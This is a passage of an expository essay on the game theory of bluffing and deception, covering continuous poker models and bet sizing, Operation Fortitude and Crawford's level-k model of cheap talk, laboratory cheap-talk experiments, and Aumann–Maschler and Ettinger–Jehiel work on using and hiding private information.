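| 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.22 | check |
| 0.60 | 1.20 | 0.49 | check |
| 0.90 | 1.80 | 2.29 | bet for value |

A bluff earns 2/9 of a chip on average with any hand below 5/9, because Ben calls only with hands that beat it. A check earns more with a better hand. Ann therefore gives up very little by bluffing with a 0.05, which would almost never win a showdown, but much more by bluffing with a 0.30. Ferguson and Ferguson note that professional gamblers know from experience to bluff with their worst hands.

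Suppose Ann breaks the rule by checking the lowest ninth of her hands and bluffing with those between 3/9 and 4/9. She bluffs just as often as before, but her average gain falls from 1/9 to 1/27 of a chip, even if Ben doesn't adapt.

The rule depends on the free showdown that a check provides. Ferguson and Ferguson show this with a game, first studied by Bellman and Blackwell, in which Ann can fold, make a small bet or make a large one. If the small bet is zero, it amounts to a check and the game is von Neumann's. With bets of one and two chips, Ann should fold her worst hands and bluff with better ones, much as in *la relance*. If the small bet is half a chip, she never folds, and she can make her large bluffs with her worst hands.

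The same contrast appears when Ben has more options. Ferguson, Ferguson and Gawargy, in *Uniform(0,1) Two-Person Poker Models*, let him raise Ann's bet, which means matching it and betting more. With bets and raises the size of the pot, he makes his bluffing raises with hands between about 0.55 and 0.57, just below those good enough to call. He would otherwise fold these hands, so he gives up no chance of winning a showdown by raising. In another version he cannot raise but can bet after Ann checks. This gives him the advantage, and Ann loses a twelfth of a chip per hand. In both versions a third of the pot-sized bets are still bluffs.

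Ganzfried and Chiswick (2019), in *Most Important Fundamental Rule of Poker Strategy*, give a ten-card example in which Ben can also bet after a check. In the equilibrium they computed, Ann always checks a 1 and bluffs with a 2 half the time. She bets a 9 but checks a 10 as a trap. A check no longer guarantees her a showdown, so she has less reason to bluff with her worst card.

Poker players use a rule for calling named the *minimum defence frequency*. It is the share of hands a player must call with to keep a worthless hand from profiting by a bluff, and for a pot-sized bet it is one half. In von Neumann's game Ben calls slightly less often, four times in nine, so Ann's worst hands do profit from bluffing. He needs to deter bluffs only from her hands above 1/9, which already sometimes win if she checks. To examine the rule, Ganzfried and Chiswick solved 100,000 ten-card games with randomly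 chosen hand distributions and pot-sized bets. The single calling frequency that came closest to the computed solutions across all the games was 46.6 per cent. The computed frequency was lower when the bettor was more likely to hold the better hand.

### Two motives for bluffing

Von Neumann and Morgenstern gave two motives for bluffing. The first is to appear strong with a weak hand, so that the opponent folds a better one. The second is to gain a reputation for bluffing, so that when the player has a strong hand, the opponent may think it is weak and call.

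In their model, with a bet of two chips, Ann earns 9/81 of a chip more per hand than she would by checking everything. Her value bets directly account for 8/81 and her bluffs for the other 1/81, which is all she would lose if she stopped bluffing and Ben didn't notice.

If he did notice, he would call only with hands above 23/27, or about 0.85. Ann's value bets would then lose 4/243 of a chip per hand on average, and she would do better never to bet. She makes nearly all her profit with strong hands, but that profit depends on her sometimes betting weak ones.

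### The deal as a random device

Ann's strategy in this game is pure. She always bets a 0.05 and always checks a 0.30. Even if Ben knows her whole plan, he can't see her hand, so the deal provides all the randomness she needs, as Bellman and Blackwell observed.

This partly explains why anyone should keep to the right bluffing frequency. Unlike in Kuhn's game, Ann has a definite preference here with every hand except the two exactly on the borders. If she believes Ben calls with four ninths of his hands, she bluffs with the lowest ninth of hers because each of those bluffs pays.

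Ben has no such guidance on which hands to call with. Any hand between 1/9 and 7/9 beats all Ann's bluffs and loses to all her value bets, so a 0.70 is no better for calling than a 0.20, and with either one he earns as much by folding. He has to call with a third of these hands, but he could choose them at random. Ferguson and Ferguson show that calling with the best third is his only optimal strategy that no other strategy dominates. If Ann mistakenly bluffs with a 0.40, it earns more than a strategy that calls with a 0.20, which loses to her hand.

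Sobel's definition of deception compares what Ben believes after a message with what he would have believed after a different one. When Ann bets, Ben's probability that she holds one of her worst hands, those below 1/9, rises from 1/9 to 1/3. Her only other move, a check, would have convinced him that she had none of them, so her bluff does not deceive him by this definition. This result agrees with Sobel's claim about pure-strategy equilibria. Yet the bet also raises his probability that she holds a hand above 7/9 from 2/9 to 2/3, and it makes him fold many hands that would have won. It is hard to see why Ann should count as deceiving him in Kuhn's game, where she sometimes checks her worst card, but not here, where she always bets her worst hands.

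### Choosing the size of the bet

If the players fix the bet before the deal, its size affects all three cut-offs.

| Bet | Ann bluffs below | Ben calls above | Ann value bets above | Bluffs among her bets | Ann's gain per hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.400 | 0.700 | 1/4 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.111 | 0.556 | 0.778 | 1/3 | 0.111 |
| 4 | 0.100 | 0.700 | 0.850 | 2/5 | 0.100 |
| 10 | 0.065 | 0.844 | 0.922 | 5/11 | 0.065 |

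Ann's best fixed bet is two chips, the size of the pot. A small bet wins little when Ben calls, but a very large one is too risky with most hands, and Ben rarely calls it.

In real poker, players usually choose the size of a bet after seeing their cards, so the size may reveal the hand to an opponent. Ferguson and Ferguson's *The Endgame in Poker* discusses this danger in a game where Ann holds either a certain winner or a certain loser, as she did with her ace and her two. It reports Cutler's result that, unless winners are very common, she should bet the maximum with every winner and every bluff. If she bets less, Ben can exploit this without risk.

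With hands of every strength, Ann can do better by varying her bets. Newman (1959), in *A Model for “Real” Poker*, allowed bets of any size and found that the game is then worth 1/7 of a chip to her, compared with 1/9 when she can bet only the pot. She checks hands between 1/7 and 4/7. Above 4/7 she bets more the stronger her hand is, and below 1/7 she bets more the weaker it is. For every size of bet, then, there is one strong hand and one weak hand that she might hold:

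strong hand = 1 − 12/[7(*B* + 2)²]

weak hand = 4(3*B* + 2)/[7(*B* + 2)³].

Ben calls a bet of *B* with hands above 1 − 12/[7(*B* + 2)].

| Bet | Ann's strong hand | Ann's weak hand | Ben calls above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.726 | 0.128 | 0.314 |
| 2 | 0.893 | 0.071 | 0.571 |
| 10 | 0.988 | 0.011 | 0.857 |

Ben can now learn a great deal from Ann's bet. If she bets two chips, he knows her hand is either 0.893 or 0.071, but not which. Ferguson and colleagues warn that Ann's strategy would be a poor one if Ben could raise.

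Most poker games set a minimum bet, and players can bet no more than the chips in front of them. In *Limit Continuous Poker*, Spears (2026) solved the game with a lower and an upper limit on the bet. If Ann can bet anything from half the pot to twice the pot, she gains 0.134 of a chip per hand, close to the 0.143 she gets with no limits. The formula for the value has an unexpected symmetry, so limits of half the pot and five pots are worth as much to Ann as limits of a fifth of the pot and two pots. Wider limits never hurt her on average, but they can reduce what she earns with particular hands, because Ben adjusts his calls.

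### Are pure bluffs an accident of the model?

Norman (2012), in *Bluffing as a Mixed Strategy*, doubts that bluffing is ever a pure strategy. He observes that poker players sometimes, but not always, make a big bluff with the worst possible hand. He argues that von Neumann's solution avoids randomness only because Ann can bet just one amount.

Suppose Ann and Ben are playing the solution for a bet of two chips, and the rules now allow Ann to bet one chip as well. If Ben calls the smaller bet less than 59 per cent of the time, Ann does better with her worst hands by bluffing with one chip than with two. But if he calls it more than 44 per cent of the time, she can profitably bet one chip with a hand of 7/9, which she is supposed to check, because more than half the hands he calls with are worse than hers. No calling rate avoids both problems, so the old strategies are no longer in equilibrium.

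A larger bet causes the same kind of problem. If Ann may bet four chips, Ben must call at least 30 per cent of the time to deter her bluffs, but no more than 22 per cent to keep her from making the larger bet with her best hands. Norman proves that von Neumann's solution holds only if there is a single possible bet.

Newman's solution passes this test because Ann already uses every size of bet, but Norman rejects it too. The chance that she bets any exact amount is zero, so Ben would have to divide zero by zero to work out from Bayes' rule whether she is bluffing. Norman therefore approximates the game with a finite set of hands and bets. He gives equal weight to the two hands with which Ann makes each bet, and finds that Ben's calling rule is correct for only one size of bet, two fifths of a chip.

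To repair the solution, he makes the size of the bluffs random. If Ben follows Newman's calling rule, a bluff of any size earns Ann 2/7 of a chip with any hand below 1/7. She can therefore always bluff with these hands and randomize only the size of the bet, using probabilities that leave Ben indifferent about calling each bet.

Spears shows that the argument is wrong to treat the two hands behind a bet as equally likely, because the size of Ann's bet changes faster with some hands than with others. For example, she bets between 2 and 2.1 chips with strong hands from about 0.893 to 0.898 and with weak hands from about 0.069 to 0.071, a range only about half as wide. Roughly a third of these bets are therefore bluffs, which is the share Ben needs to break even when he calls a pot-sized bet. The same calculation works for every bet size, so Newman's pure bluffs are in equilibrium after all.

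Norman is right that von Neumann's cut-offs fail once Ann can choose the size of her bet, and Norman's random bluffs earn her just as much as Newman's bluffs do. But although the extra bet sizes allow her to randomise, she doesn't have to.

Real packs are finite, so no bet a player makes has probability zero. In *von Neumann and Newman Pokers with Finite Decks*, Krityakierne, Thanatipanonda and Zeilberger (2024) solved both games with numbered cards. With a bet of two chips, pure bluffing first appears in a pack of seven cards. With nine cards, the solution matches von Neumann's exactly. Ann bets the 1, the 8 and the 9, Ben calls with a 6 or higher, and Ann gains 1/9 of a chip per hand. As the pack grows, the value of the finite Newman game approaches 1/7.

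When the cut-off falls within a card instead of between two cards, Ann has to randomise, but only with that border card. In Kuhn's pack the border card is her only worthless card, so all her bluffing there is random.

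## The D-Day feint: lying about intentions

A general can lie about what he plans to do, whereas a poker player hides a card that has already been dealt. The general also risks less than a poker player who bluffs, because he loses almost nothing if the enemy sees through a false report. In 1944 the Allies encouraged the Germans to expect an invasion of France at the Pas de Calais, but landed in Normandy. In *Lying for Strategic Advantage* (2001), the economist Vincent Crawford argues that standard game theory has trouble explaining such lies. His alternative, published in final form in 2003, adds players who reason only a few steps ahead.

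### Operation Fortitude

The Pas de Calais was the obvious place to invade. The Channel is narrowest there, which gave ships the shortest crossing and British-based fighters the most time over the invasion area, according to HistoryNet. The Germans expected the attack there and had built their strongest defences to meet it. The Allied command chose Normandy instead and hid that choice with a deception plan, Operation Fortitude. One half of the plan, described in *What's the context* (2014), a British government history page, suggested an invasion of Norway. The other half, Fortitude South, had two aims, according to English Heritage's *D-Day's Bodyguard*. Before the landing, it was to reinforce the German belief that the attack would come at Calais. Afterwards, it was to make Normandy look like a diversion, so that German troops would stay at Calais and wait for the main attack.

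The planners put General George Patton in command of a largely fictitious army group in south-east England. *Feints* (Hendricks and McAfee, 2006) mentions plywood aircraft, inflatable tanks, rubber landing craft in the Thames estuary and large volumes of coded radio traffic for the Germans to intercept. Colonel David Strangeways, who rewrote the plan, thought dummy tanks and aircraft a waste of effort because German planes could no longer fly over England to see them. He relied mainly on radio and double agents. The best known agent was Juan Pujol, codenamed Garbo (MI5, *Agent GARBO*). The Germans believed he was spying for them, and he sent them a steady stream of reports from invented sub-agents.

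On 9 June, three days after the landing, Garbo told his German contact that Normandy was a distraction and the main attack was still to come at Calais. Thames & Hudson's *GARBO* calls this message a critical intervention. By Hendricks and McAfee's count, nineteen German divisions stayed at the Pas de Calais after D-Day, and the Allies kept up the threat by dropping two bombs there for every one they dropped on Normandy. The BBC's *The piece of paper that fooled Hitler* reports that the Allies knew the deception was working because British codebreakers had read a German message showing that German intelligence believed the story.

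### A free message between enemies

Crawford reduces this to a small zero-sum game. The Allies attack Calais or Normandy, and the Germans defend one or the other without seeing the Allies' choice. The table gives the Allies' payoffs, and the Germans lose the same amounts.

| | Germans defend Calais | Germans defend Normandy |
|---|---|---|
| **Allies attack Calais** | 0 | *a* |
| **Allies attack Normandy** | 1 | 0 |

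An undefended Calais is worth more to the Allies than an undefended Normandy, so *a* is greater than 1. Otherwise the game is much like matching pennies, and indifference conditions solve it in the same way. If the Allies attack Calais with probability *p*, the Germans lose *ap* on average by defending Normandy and 1 − *p* by defending Calais. These are equal when *p* = 1/(1 + *a*). By the same reasoning, the Germans defend Normandy with probability 1/(1 + *a*), and the value of the game to the Allies is *a*/(1 + *a*).

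Suppose *a* is 1.5. The Allies then attack Calais 40 per cent of the time and the Germans defend it 60 per cent of the time. The Allies attack the more valuable target less often because the Germans are more likely to be waiting there. An attack on Normandy while the Germans defend Calais, as happened in 1944, has a probability of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. An attack on an undefended Calais, which would be better for the Allies, has a probability of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16.

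Suppose the Allies first send a message, either "Calais" or "Normandy". The message is cheap talk, and in equilibrium the Germans must ignore it. The proof takes four steps.

1. The message cannot change the value of the game. The Germans can disregard what they hear and mix as before, which holds the Allies to *a*/(1 + *a*). The Allies can say anything at all and mix as before, which guarantees them the same amount.
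2. Take any message that the Allies sometimes send, and let *p* be the probability that they attack Calais after sending it. The Germans know the Allied strategy, so they choose the smaller of the two losses, *ap* and 1 − *p*. The first rises with *p* and the second falls, so the smaller one is largest where the two are equal. There, at *p* = 1/(1 + *a*), it is exactly *a*/(1 + *a*).
3. If the Allies attacked Calais with any other probability after some message, they would therefore average less than *a*/(1 + *a*) after it, and no other message could make up the difference. So *p* is the same after every message they send, and the Germans learn nothing from any of them.
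4. The Germans must also respond to every message in the same way. If one message made them defend Normandy more often than 1/(1 + *a*), the Allies would send it and attack Calais. If it made them defend Normandy less often, the Allies would send it and attack Normandy. Either way the Allies would earn more than the value of the game.

In *Deceived while Rational?*, Crawford (2019) explains that any message that informed the Germans would help them and so hurt the Allies, who would do better to make it uninformative. This argument doesn't apply to a bet in Kuhn's poker, because betting puts chips at risk, and a player risks more by betting with a 1 than with a 3.

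The result also depends on the two sides being enemies. Crawford and Sobel showed in 1982 how much a free message can convey when interests partly agree. Suppose an adviser knows the quality of an investment, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A client chooses a number and wants it to match the quality, while the adviser wants it to be 0.1 higher. If the client took exact reports at face value, the adviser would add 0.1 to each one. But the adviser can credibly say whether the quality is above or below 0.3, and the client then chooses the middle of that range, 0.65 or 0.15. When the quality is exactly 0.3, the adviser wants the client to choose 0.4, which is halfway between those two numbers, so both reports are equally good. At any other quality, the adviser prefers the true report.

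Crawford and Sobel proved that in every equilibrium of such a game the sender reveals only which interval the truth falls in. The further apart the preferences are, the less the sender can convey. In this example, an adviser who wants the number to be at least 0.25 too high can convey nothing. The theory explains why advisers are vague but not why exaggeration works. It also implies that the Allies had no reason to build a fake army to deceive the Germans.

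### Feints that cost something

Hendricks and McAfee answer that the Allies had to give up something to send their message. In their model, an attacker divides a fixed force between two places, so troops sent to the wrong place are missing from the right one. The defender cannot see the division but receives a signal, such as an intelligence report, that points to one place or the other. The more of the force the attacker sends to a place, the more likely the signal is to point there.

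The attacker's best strategy depends on how reliable the signal is. Suppose only one of the two battles matters, each side has one unit of force, and the attacker's payoff is the attacking force at that battle minus the defending force. If the signal is very noisy, a tiny diversion makes it useless. The defender then splits the troops evenly, and the attacker sends nearly everything to the real target and earns about 1 − 1/2 = 1/2.

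When the defender has a very reliable signal, the attacker has to randomise, sometimes sending the whole force to the real target and sometimes sending most of it to the other. A small diversion can't hide the main force from such a defender, and if the attacker always uses a large one, a defender who knows this will take the signal to mean the opposite. In the extreme case, the defender puts three quarters of the troops where the signal points. An all-out attack then earns 1 − 3/4 = 1/4, and a sneak attack with half the force earns 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4.

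One signal between these extremes points to each place with a probability equal to the share of the force there. The attacker earns nothing against such a signal. Better intelligence for the defender therefore hurts the attacker only up to that point. Beyond it, better intelligence helps the attacker, because a smaller share of the force can produce a convincing false signal. In the noisy case, too, the defender rationally follows the signal to some extent and is sometimes wrong. Hendricks and McAfee treat the Normandy landing as an example of the noisy case, with most of the force at the real target and a small feint elsewhere.

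Crawford, whose own paper responded to an early version of theirs, has three objections. Faking an army takes far fewer resources than sending one, so Fortitude resembles cheap talk more than a division of forces. Their main model also treats the two places as equivalent, so it cannot explain why the Allies did not feint at Normandy and attack Calais, the more valuable target. Finally, the equilibrium requires both sides to know each other's strategies and sometimes to mix in proportions that depend on the exact reliability of the signal, which is a lot to expect of commanders who will play the game once.

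The evidence is mixed on whether the feint used up resources. Garbo's reports took almost none, but the Allies could have used the bombs they dropped on Calais in Normandy. Hendricks and McAfee also considered a version in which Calais was the easier target, and found that the attacker still chooses the place at random and then divides the force in the same two ways. This shows that their results don't depend on symmetry, but it doesn't answer Crawford, who thinks a theory shouldn't leave the choice between Calais and Normandy to chance. His third objection also applies to that choice, but it is weaker against the division of troops, which isn't random in the noisy case.

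### Liars, believers and sophisticated players

Crawford keeps the same message but assumes that some players, whom he calls Mortal, follow simple rules. The simplest attacker tells the truth, and the simplest defender believes him. An attacker who thinks one step further expects to be believed, so he announces Normandy and attacks Calais. A defender who expects this lie defends Calais when he hears "Normandy" and Normandy when he hears "Calais". An attacker who expects the defender to reverse the message tells the truth, and so on. This is *level-k reasoning*, in which players think a small, fixed number of steps beyond a naive starting point.

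Mortal attackers either tell the truth or lie, and Mortal defenders either believe the message or invert it, however many steps of reasoning they take. All Mortal attackers attack Calais. Those who reason at all expect to fool the defender completely, so they choose the more valuable target, and Crawford assumes that the simplest truth-teller attacks Calais too. The other players are *sophisticated*. They know how common each type is but not which type they face, and each plays a best response to the whole population, including the sophisticated players on the other side.

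An example shows how this leads to Fortitude. Let *a* be 1.4. Among defenders, 45 per cent are believers, 15 per cent are inverters and 40 per cent are sophisticated. Among attackers, 60 per cent are liars, 20 per cent are truth-tellers and 20 per cent are sophisticated. Suppose for now that sophisticated defenders always defend Calais. A sophisticated attacker has four options.

| Announce | Attack | Who defends the wrong place | Average payoff |
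|---|---|---|---|
| Calais | Calais | inverters | 1.4 × 0.15 = 0.21 |
| Normandy | Calais | believers | 1.4 × 0.45 = 0.63 |
| Normandy | Normandy | inverters and sophisticated defenders | 0.55 |
| Calais | Normandy | believers and sophisticated defenders | 0.85 |

The last row represents Operation Fortitude. Calais is the more valuable target, but only believers would leave it open. Both believers and sophisticated defenders leave Normandy open.

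Sophisticated defenders do best to defend Calais whatever message they hear. If they hear "Normandy", the attacker must be a liar, who will attack Calais. If they hear "Calais", the attacker is equally likely to be a truth-teller, who will attack Calais, or a sophisticated player, who will attack Normandy. Their average loss is then 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 if they defend Calais and 0.5 × 1.4 = 0.7 if they defend Normandy. Neither side therefore has a reason to change its strategy.

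More generally, suppose believers outnumber inverters. The feint at Calais then beats the opposite feint when

*a* × (share of believers) + (share of inverters) < 1,

and sophisticated defenders accept the risk of being wrong about Normandy when

share of sophisticated attackers < *a* × (share of truth-tellers).

Crawford calculates these conditions for *a* = 1.4, with three believers to every inverter and three liars to every truth-teller. Believers must then make up less than 58 per cent of defenders, and sophisticated players less than 26 per cent of attackers. He considers both ranges plausible.

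If believers are more common than that, sophisticated attackers announce Normandy and attack Calais. Crawford thinks this case is less realistic. With three believers to every inverter, it would mean that fewer than one defender in four is sophisticated. Sophisticated defenders would still defend Calais, so the attacker fools only the believers. In the 2019 lecture, Crawford says that sophisticated attackers don't try for the more valuable win in any sensible equilibrium, which goes further than his 2001 analysis.

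Sophisticated attackers average 0.85 in the example, compared with 0.63 for liars, 0.21 for truth-tellers and 0.58 in the standard equilibrium. They keep this advantage only while they are rare. If they are too common for the condition above, and believers make up less than 42 per cent of defenders, sophisticated players on both sides have to mix. Every type then averages what the standard theory predicts. Crawford suggests that sophisticated players would multiply until their advantage disappeared, after which nothing would drive the simpler types out.

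Before hearing any message, a sophisticated defender puts the chance of a Normandy landing at 20 per cent, because only sophisticated attackers land there. The announcement "Calais" rules out the liars and raises that chance to 50 per cent, so the false message moves the defender's belief towards the truth. By Sobel's definition it does not deceive this defender, since the other message would have made an attack on Calais seem certain. On this account, a sophisticated German command would have guarded Calais with or without Fortitude, because a mistake there would have done more harm.

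The believers are the defenders who are fooled, and the standard theory does not allow for them. They think every attacker tells the truth, so they are wrong about the attacker's strategy as well as the target. In the example, they lose an average of 1.04 per game, five times as much as sophisticated defenders.

### Level-k reasoning in the laboratory

Experimenters can look for the same kinds of reasoning in volunteers, though no one can count the believers and inverters in the German high command. Crawford's main evidence is an experiment by Wang, Spezio and Camerer, published in 2010. A sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and sent a receiver a message from 1 to 5. The receiver saw only the message and chose an action from 1 to 5. Receivers did best when their action matched the true number, while senders did best when the action exceeded it by *b*, which was 0, 1 or 2 depending on the treatment.

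When *b* was 0, senders told the truth and receivers believed them, as in the most informative equilibrium. Under the same equilibrium, when *b* was 1, senders should have revealed only whether the number was 1, and receivers who learned that it was not should have chosen 3 or 4. When *b* was 2, messages should have conveyed nothing, and receivers should always have chosen 3. Senders did exaggerate when *b* was 1 or 2, but their messages still rose with the true number and so revealed more than any equilibrium allows. Receivers trusted the messages too much and chose higher actions than they should have. The experimenters call the excess of information *overcommunication*.

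Level-k reasoning accounts for both mistakes. It starts from a level-0 sender who tells the truth and a receiver who believes the message. A level-1 sender adds *b* to the true number, and a level-1 receiver subtracts *b* from the message. Level-2 players add or subtract 2*b*, and so on. When *b* is 1 and the true number is 2, senders at levels 0 to 3 say 2, 3, 4 and 5. Each level removes some of the original honesty, but the message still carries some information. Crawford reports that choices in the experiment closely matched levels 1, 2 and 3.

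That correspondence is weak evidence if it rests on a single message, because when the true number is 2, every message except 1 fits some level. A better test is whether one person's choices fit the same level across rounds and across games.

Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, repeated the experiment with Taiwanese subjects and gave the same people a simpler version with only three numbers. They found overcommunication again and could sort their subjects into levels, but behaviour was closer to equilibrium in the simpler game. The depth of people's reasoning, or at least how well a level describes it, thus seems to depend on the game.

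Other experiments raise doubts about the mechanism. In Minozzi and Woon (2016), two senders with private interests competed to influence one receiver and had many possible messages to choose from. The senders consistently exaggerated, and did so more as the experiment went on, until communication broke down. Iterated reasoning and learning from experience only partly explained this behaviour, and a naive habit of exaggerating fitted it better. Lafky, Lai and Lim distinguish level-k explanations of overcommunication from those based on preferences, such as a dislike of lying, which could also make messages more truthful than equilibrium predicts. Numbered messages probably don't cause these patterns, since both exaggeration and overcommunication persisted when senders could write in their own words (*Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games*).

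An experiment by Brocas, Carrillo, Camerer and Wang, which Crawford also describes, tests level-k reasoning without messages. Two players decide at the same time whether to bet or pass. There are three equally likely states, A, B and C. If both bet, they receive the amounts in the table. Otherwise, each gets 10.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 25 | 5 | 20 |
| Player 2 | 0 | 30 | 5 |

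Player 1 learns only whether the state is C, and player 2 learns only whether it is A. Player 2 should never bet in A, because a bet there cannot earn anything. So when player 1 is told that the state is not C, player 1 can expect at most 5 from betting, rather than the average of 15 from the 25 and the 5, and passing is better. When player 2 is told that the state is not A, player 2 should realise that player 1 will bet only in C, where player 2 gets 5. Both therefore pass, except that player 1 will offer a bet in C, which player 2 always refuses.

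Half the subjects in the experiment bet, fewer than if they had all been level-1 players, who treat the other player's decision as random. In that case, every player 1 and two thirds of player 2s would have been willing to bet. The subjects' choices fell into clusters that matched levels 1, 2 and 3, plus one that the experimenters called irrational. This is better evidence for level-k thinking than a general tendency to exaggerate, because each level predicts a different pattern of bets. It does not directly support the model of D-Day, because level-1 players in this game start from random opponents, whereas Crawford's attackers start from telling the truth and his defenders from believing it.

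### Does the model predict the feint?

Crawford justifies the different starting points by arguing that someone who hears a message, even from an enemy, first has to understand its literal meaning, and only then considers the sender's motives. That is reasonable, and it fixes the starting point for games with messages before anyone looks at the results. The proportions of the types are harder to justify. Crawford says they reflect "simple, portable facts" about behaviour that people can learn from other conflicts. Hsieh and Wang's results cast doubt on this, since their subjects came closer to equilibrium when they played a simpler version of the same game.

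With other proportions, the model explains a truthful message equally well. In the Chinese novel *Three Kingdoms*, the defeated general Cao Cao can flee by an easy main road or by the difficult Huarong Road. His pursuer, Kongming, waits on the Huarong Road and lights campfires there. Cao Cao takes the smoke for a trick to scare him off, chooses that road and is caught. In Crawford's model, a truthful message works this way when receivers who invert messages outnumber those who believe them. The model therefore can't predict whether a clever sender will lie unless the proportions are known. It does predict, for a wide range of proportions, that the sender will settle for the less valuable win, as both Kongming and the Allies did. But Crawford chose both stories, one of them fictional, because they have this feature.

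The value of *a* is also a guess, because nobody in 1944 measured how much more an undefended Calais was worth. With the same three-to-one ratios, believers must make up less than 70 per cent of defenders if *a* is 1.1, but less than 43 per cent if it is 2.

Even with these numbers, a single event provides little evidence for one theory over the other. For *a* = 1.4, the probability that the Allies attack Normandy while the Germans defend Calais is 0.34 in the standard equilibrium. In the example above, it is 0.85 in Crawford's model, but only if the Allies were sophisticated. If the two theories were considered equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule would raise the probability of Crawford's to 0.85/(0.85 + 0.34), or about 71 per cent. That is a modest gain, and it depends on the Allies being sophisticated, which is unlikely in the model. If chance draws the Allies from the whole population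 of attackers, most of whom attack Calais, the probability of what happened falls to 0.20 × 0.85 = 0.17. With Crawford's ratios it is always below 0.26, because the proportion of sophisticated attackers must be lower than that, so the event then favours the standard theory.

Crawford can reply that the Allied planners were clearly sophisticated. They had thought about what the Germans expected, and they could read German messages to check. But the model requires the Germans to put the chance that the Allies were sophisticated at roughly one in four at most, which is hard to believe after almost five years of war.

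His case is stronger on the message than on the landing. In the standard theory, a message that takes no resources to send has no effect, so the Allies would have had no reason to spend months preparing one. Any explanation of Fortitude has to give the message some influence. Crawford does this by adding players who believe what they are told, and Hendricks and McAfee do it by making the message use up resources.

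Historians disagree about how much influence the deception had. A US Army bulletin, the Federation of American Scientists' *Fortitude South*, holds that double agents clearly influenced the German decision to wait for an attack at Calais, and notes that Field Marshal von Rundstedt cited Garbo's reports. The Liberation Trilogy's *A Bodyguard of Lies* points out that the German command never fully agreed on Calais, and that an intelligence brief of 5 June still expressed doubt about the invasion. The historian Mary Barbier thinks that writers have exaggerated the plan's effect on the fighting and that the landing could have succeeded without it. The nineteen divisions at Calais do not settle the matter, because Crawford's sophisticated defenders would have kept them there even without a fake army across the Channel.

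Crawford admits that the real history was far more complicated than his game. In the game, for example, the attacker sends a single message to a stranger, but Garbo was writing to people who already trusted him. Just before the landing, the Allies let him warn the Germans that it was coming, too late for the warning to be useful. Because the warning was true, his lie three days later was easier to believe. Sobel had described the general pattern in 1985, with a model in which an enemy poses as a friend and tells the truth until a lie is worth the loss of trust.

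## Telling the truth in order to lie later: the Ettinger–Jehiel experiment

The Germans took Garbo's true warning as a sign that he was on their side. A more careful enemy would have asked whether a double agent might send the same warning, and trusted him less. So what a deceiver can gain by telling the truth first depends on how well the victim understands the deceiver's plan. Standard theory assumes the victim understands it perfectly.

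### Using a secret gives it away

In the 1960s the game theorists Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler studied how a player should use a secret in a zero-sum game that lasts for many rounds. Their work first appeared in technical reports of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, as Jacquemet and Koessler (2011) recount in *Using or Hiding Private Information?*

*Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (Renault, 2018) gives an example in which a coin toss decides which of two payoff tables Ann and Ben will use in every round. Each number in the tables is the amount Ann wins and Ben loses. Only Ann learns the result of the toss. In each round, she picks a row while he picks a column. Both then see the two choices, but nobody tells Ben the payoff.

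| | Table A, Ben left | Table A, Ben right | Table B, Ben left | Table B, Ben right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann top** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Ann bottom** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If they play only once, Ann should choose top in table A and bottom in table B. Ben can only guess, so she wins half the time and averages 1/2. In a longer game, this plan reveals which table they are using. If she plays top, Ben knows it is table A and plays right from then on, so she wins nothing more.

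Ann can instead ignore what she knows and toss a coin in every round to choose her row. Ben then learns nothing, and she averages 1/4 a round whatever he does. Over ten rounds, using the secret at once earns her 1/2 in total, while ignoring it earns 2.5. She earns 2.75 if she ignores it for nine rounds and uses it in the tenth, when Ben can no longer react. In games of four or more rounds, she can do very slightly better by leaking a little information earlier, but as the game gets longer her average still falls towards 1/4, which she could earn without knowing the secret.

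In other games it pays to reveal part of a secret. Another of Aumann and Maschler's examples gives Ben three columns.

| | A, left | A, middle | A, right | B, left | B, middle | B, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann top** | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| **Ann bottom** | 4 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

If Ben learns which table they are playing, he plays middle in A or left in B, and Ann gets nothing. If he learns nothing, he plays right, and she averages nothing. Ann does better if she picks one row at the start and keeps to it for the whole game, choosing top with probability 3/4 in table A and 1/4 in table B. When Ben sees top, he puts the chance of table A at 3/4. His three columns then give Ann 3, 1 and 1 on average, so she earns at least 1 a round. She also earns at least 1 a round when he sees bottom.

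A quarter of the time, Ann picks the row that points to the wrong table. Ben's belief in the true table then falls from 1/2 to 1/4, which counts as deception by Sobel's definition. But Ben knows how often this happens and has allowed for it. Renault describes how, in this kind of learning, a person's average belief tomorrow equals their belief today. So Ann can spread Ben's beliefs out but can't shift their average.

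Aumann and Maschler proved how much an informed player can gain this way in a long game. If you graph what Ann can earn by ignoring her secret at each probability of table A, then stretch a string over the top of the graph, the string's height at the actual probability is the value of the game. Bar Castellon Koltun, Lehrer and Solan (2025) extended part of this result to games where the payoff is not the long-run average. Ann can still guarantee herself the same amount in these games, but Ben may no longer be able to prevent her from earning more.

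Jacquemet and Koessler had 33 pairs of people play the first game, with payoffs ten times as large. The informed players found it hard to hide what they knew, and their opponents picked the right column more often than they could have by guessing. Earnings were still mostly close to the theory's predictions. In five-round games, informed players averaged 2.65 a round. The theory predicted 3.07, and players in the same role who did not know the table averaged 2.10. The standard theory therefore does fairly well when the uninformed player only has to notice which row the opponent chooses.

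### Correct averages and a wrong inference

Ettinger and Jehiel's *A Theory of Deception* (2010) drops the assumption that players know each other's whole strategy. In their theory, players know how an opponent behaves on average but not how that behaviour changes from one situation to the next. They define deception as choosing actions that lead someone to a wrong inference, in order to profit from it.

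Each player sorts the opponent's decisions into groups, which Jehiel calls *analogy classes*, and knows how often the opponent takes each action in each group. The player then adopts the simplest theory that fits these frequencies, which is that the opponent behaves the same way throughout a group. Given that theory, the player is fully rational, updating beliefs by Bayes' rule and choosing a best response to them. In equilibrium, the frequencies must match how everyone actually plays.

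In a later survey, *Analogy-Based Expectation Equilibrium and Related Concepts*, Jehiel justifies this by how people learn. They meet too many situations to gather enough evidence about each, so they rely on summaries of past behaviour. They may group situations broadly because the available records are no finer, because certain features stand out, or because a few groups are easier to learn about than many.

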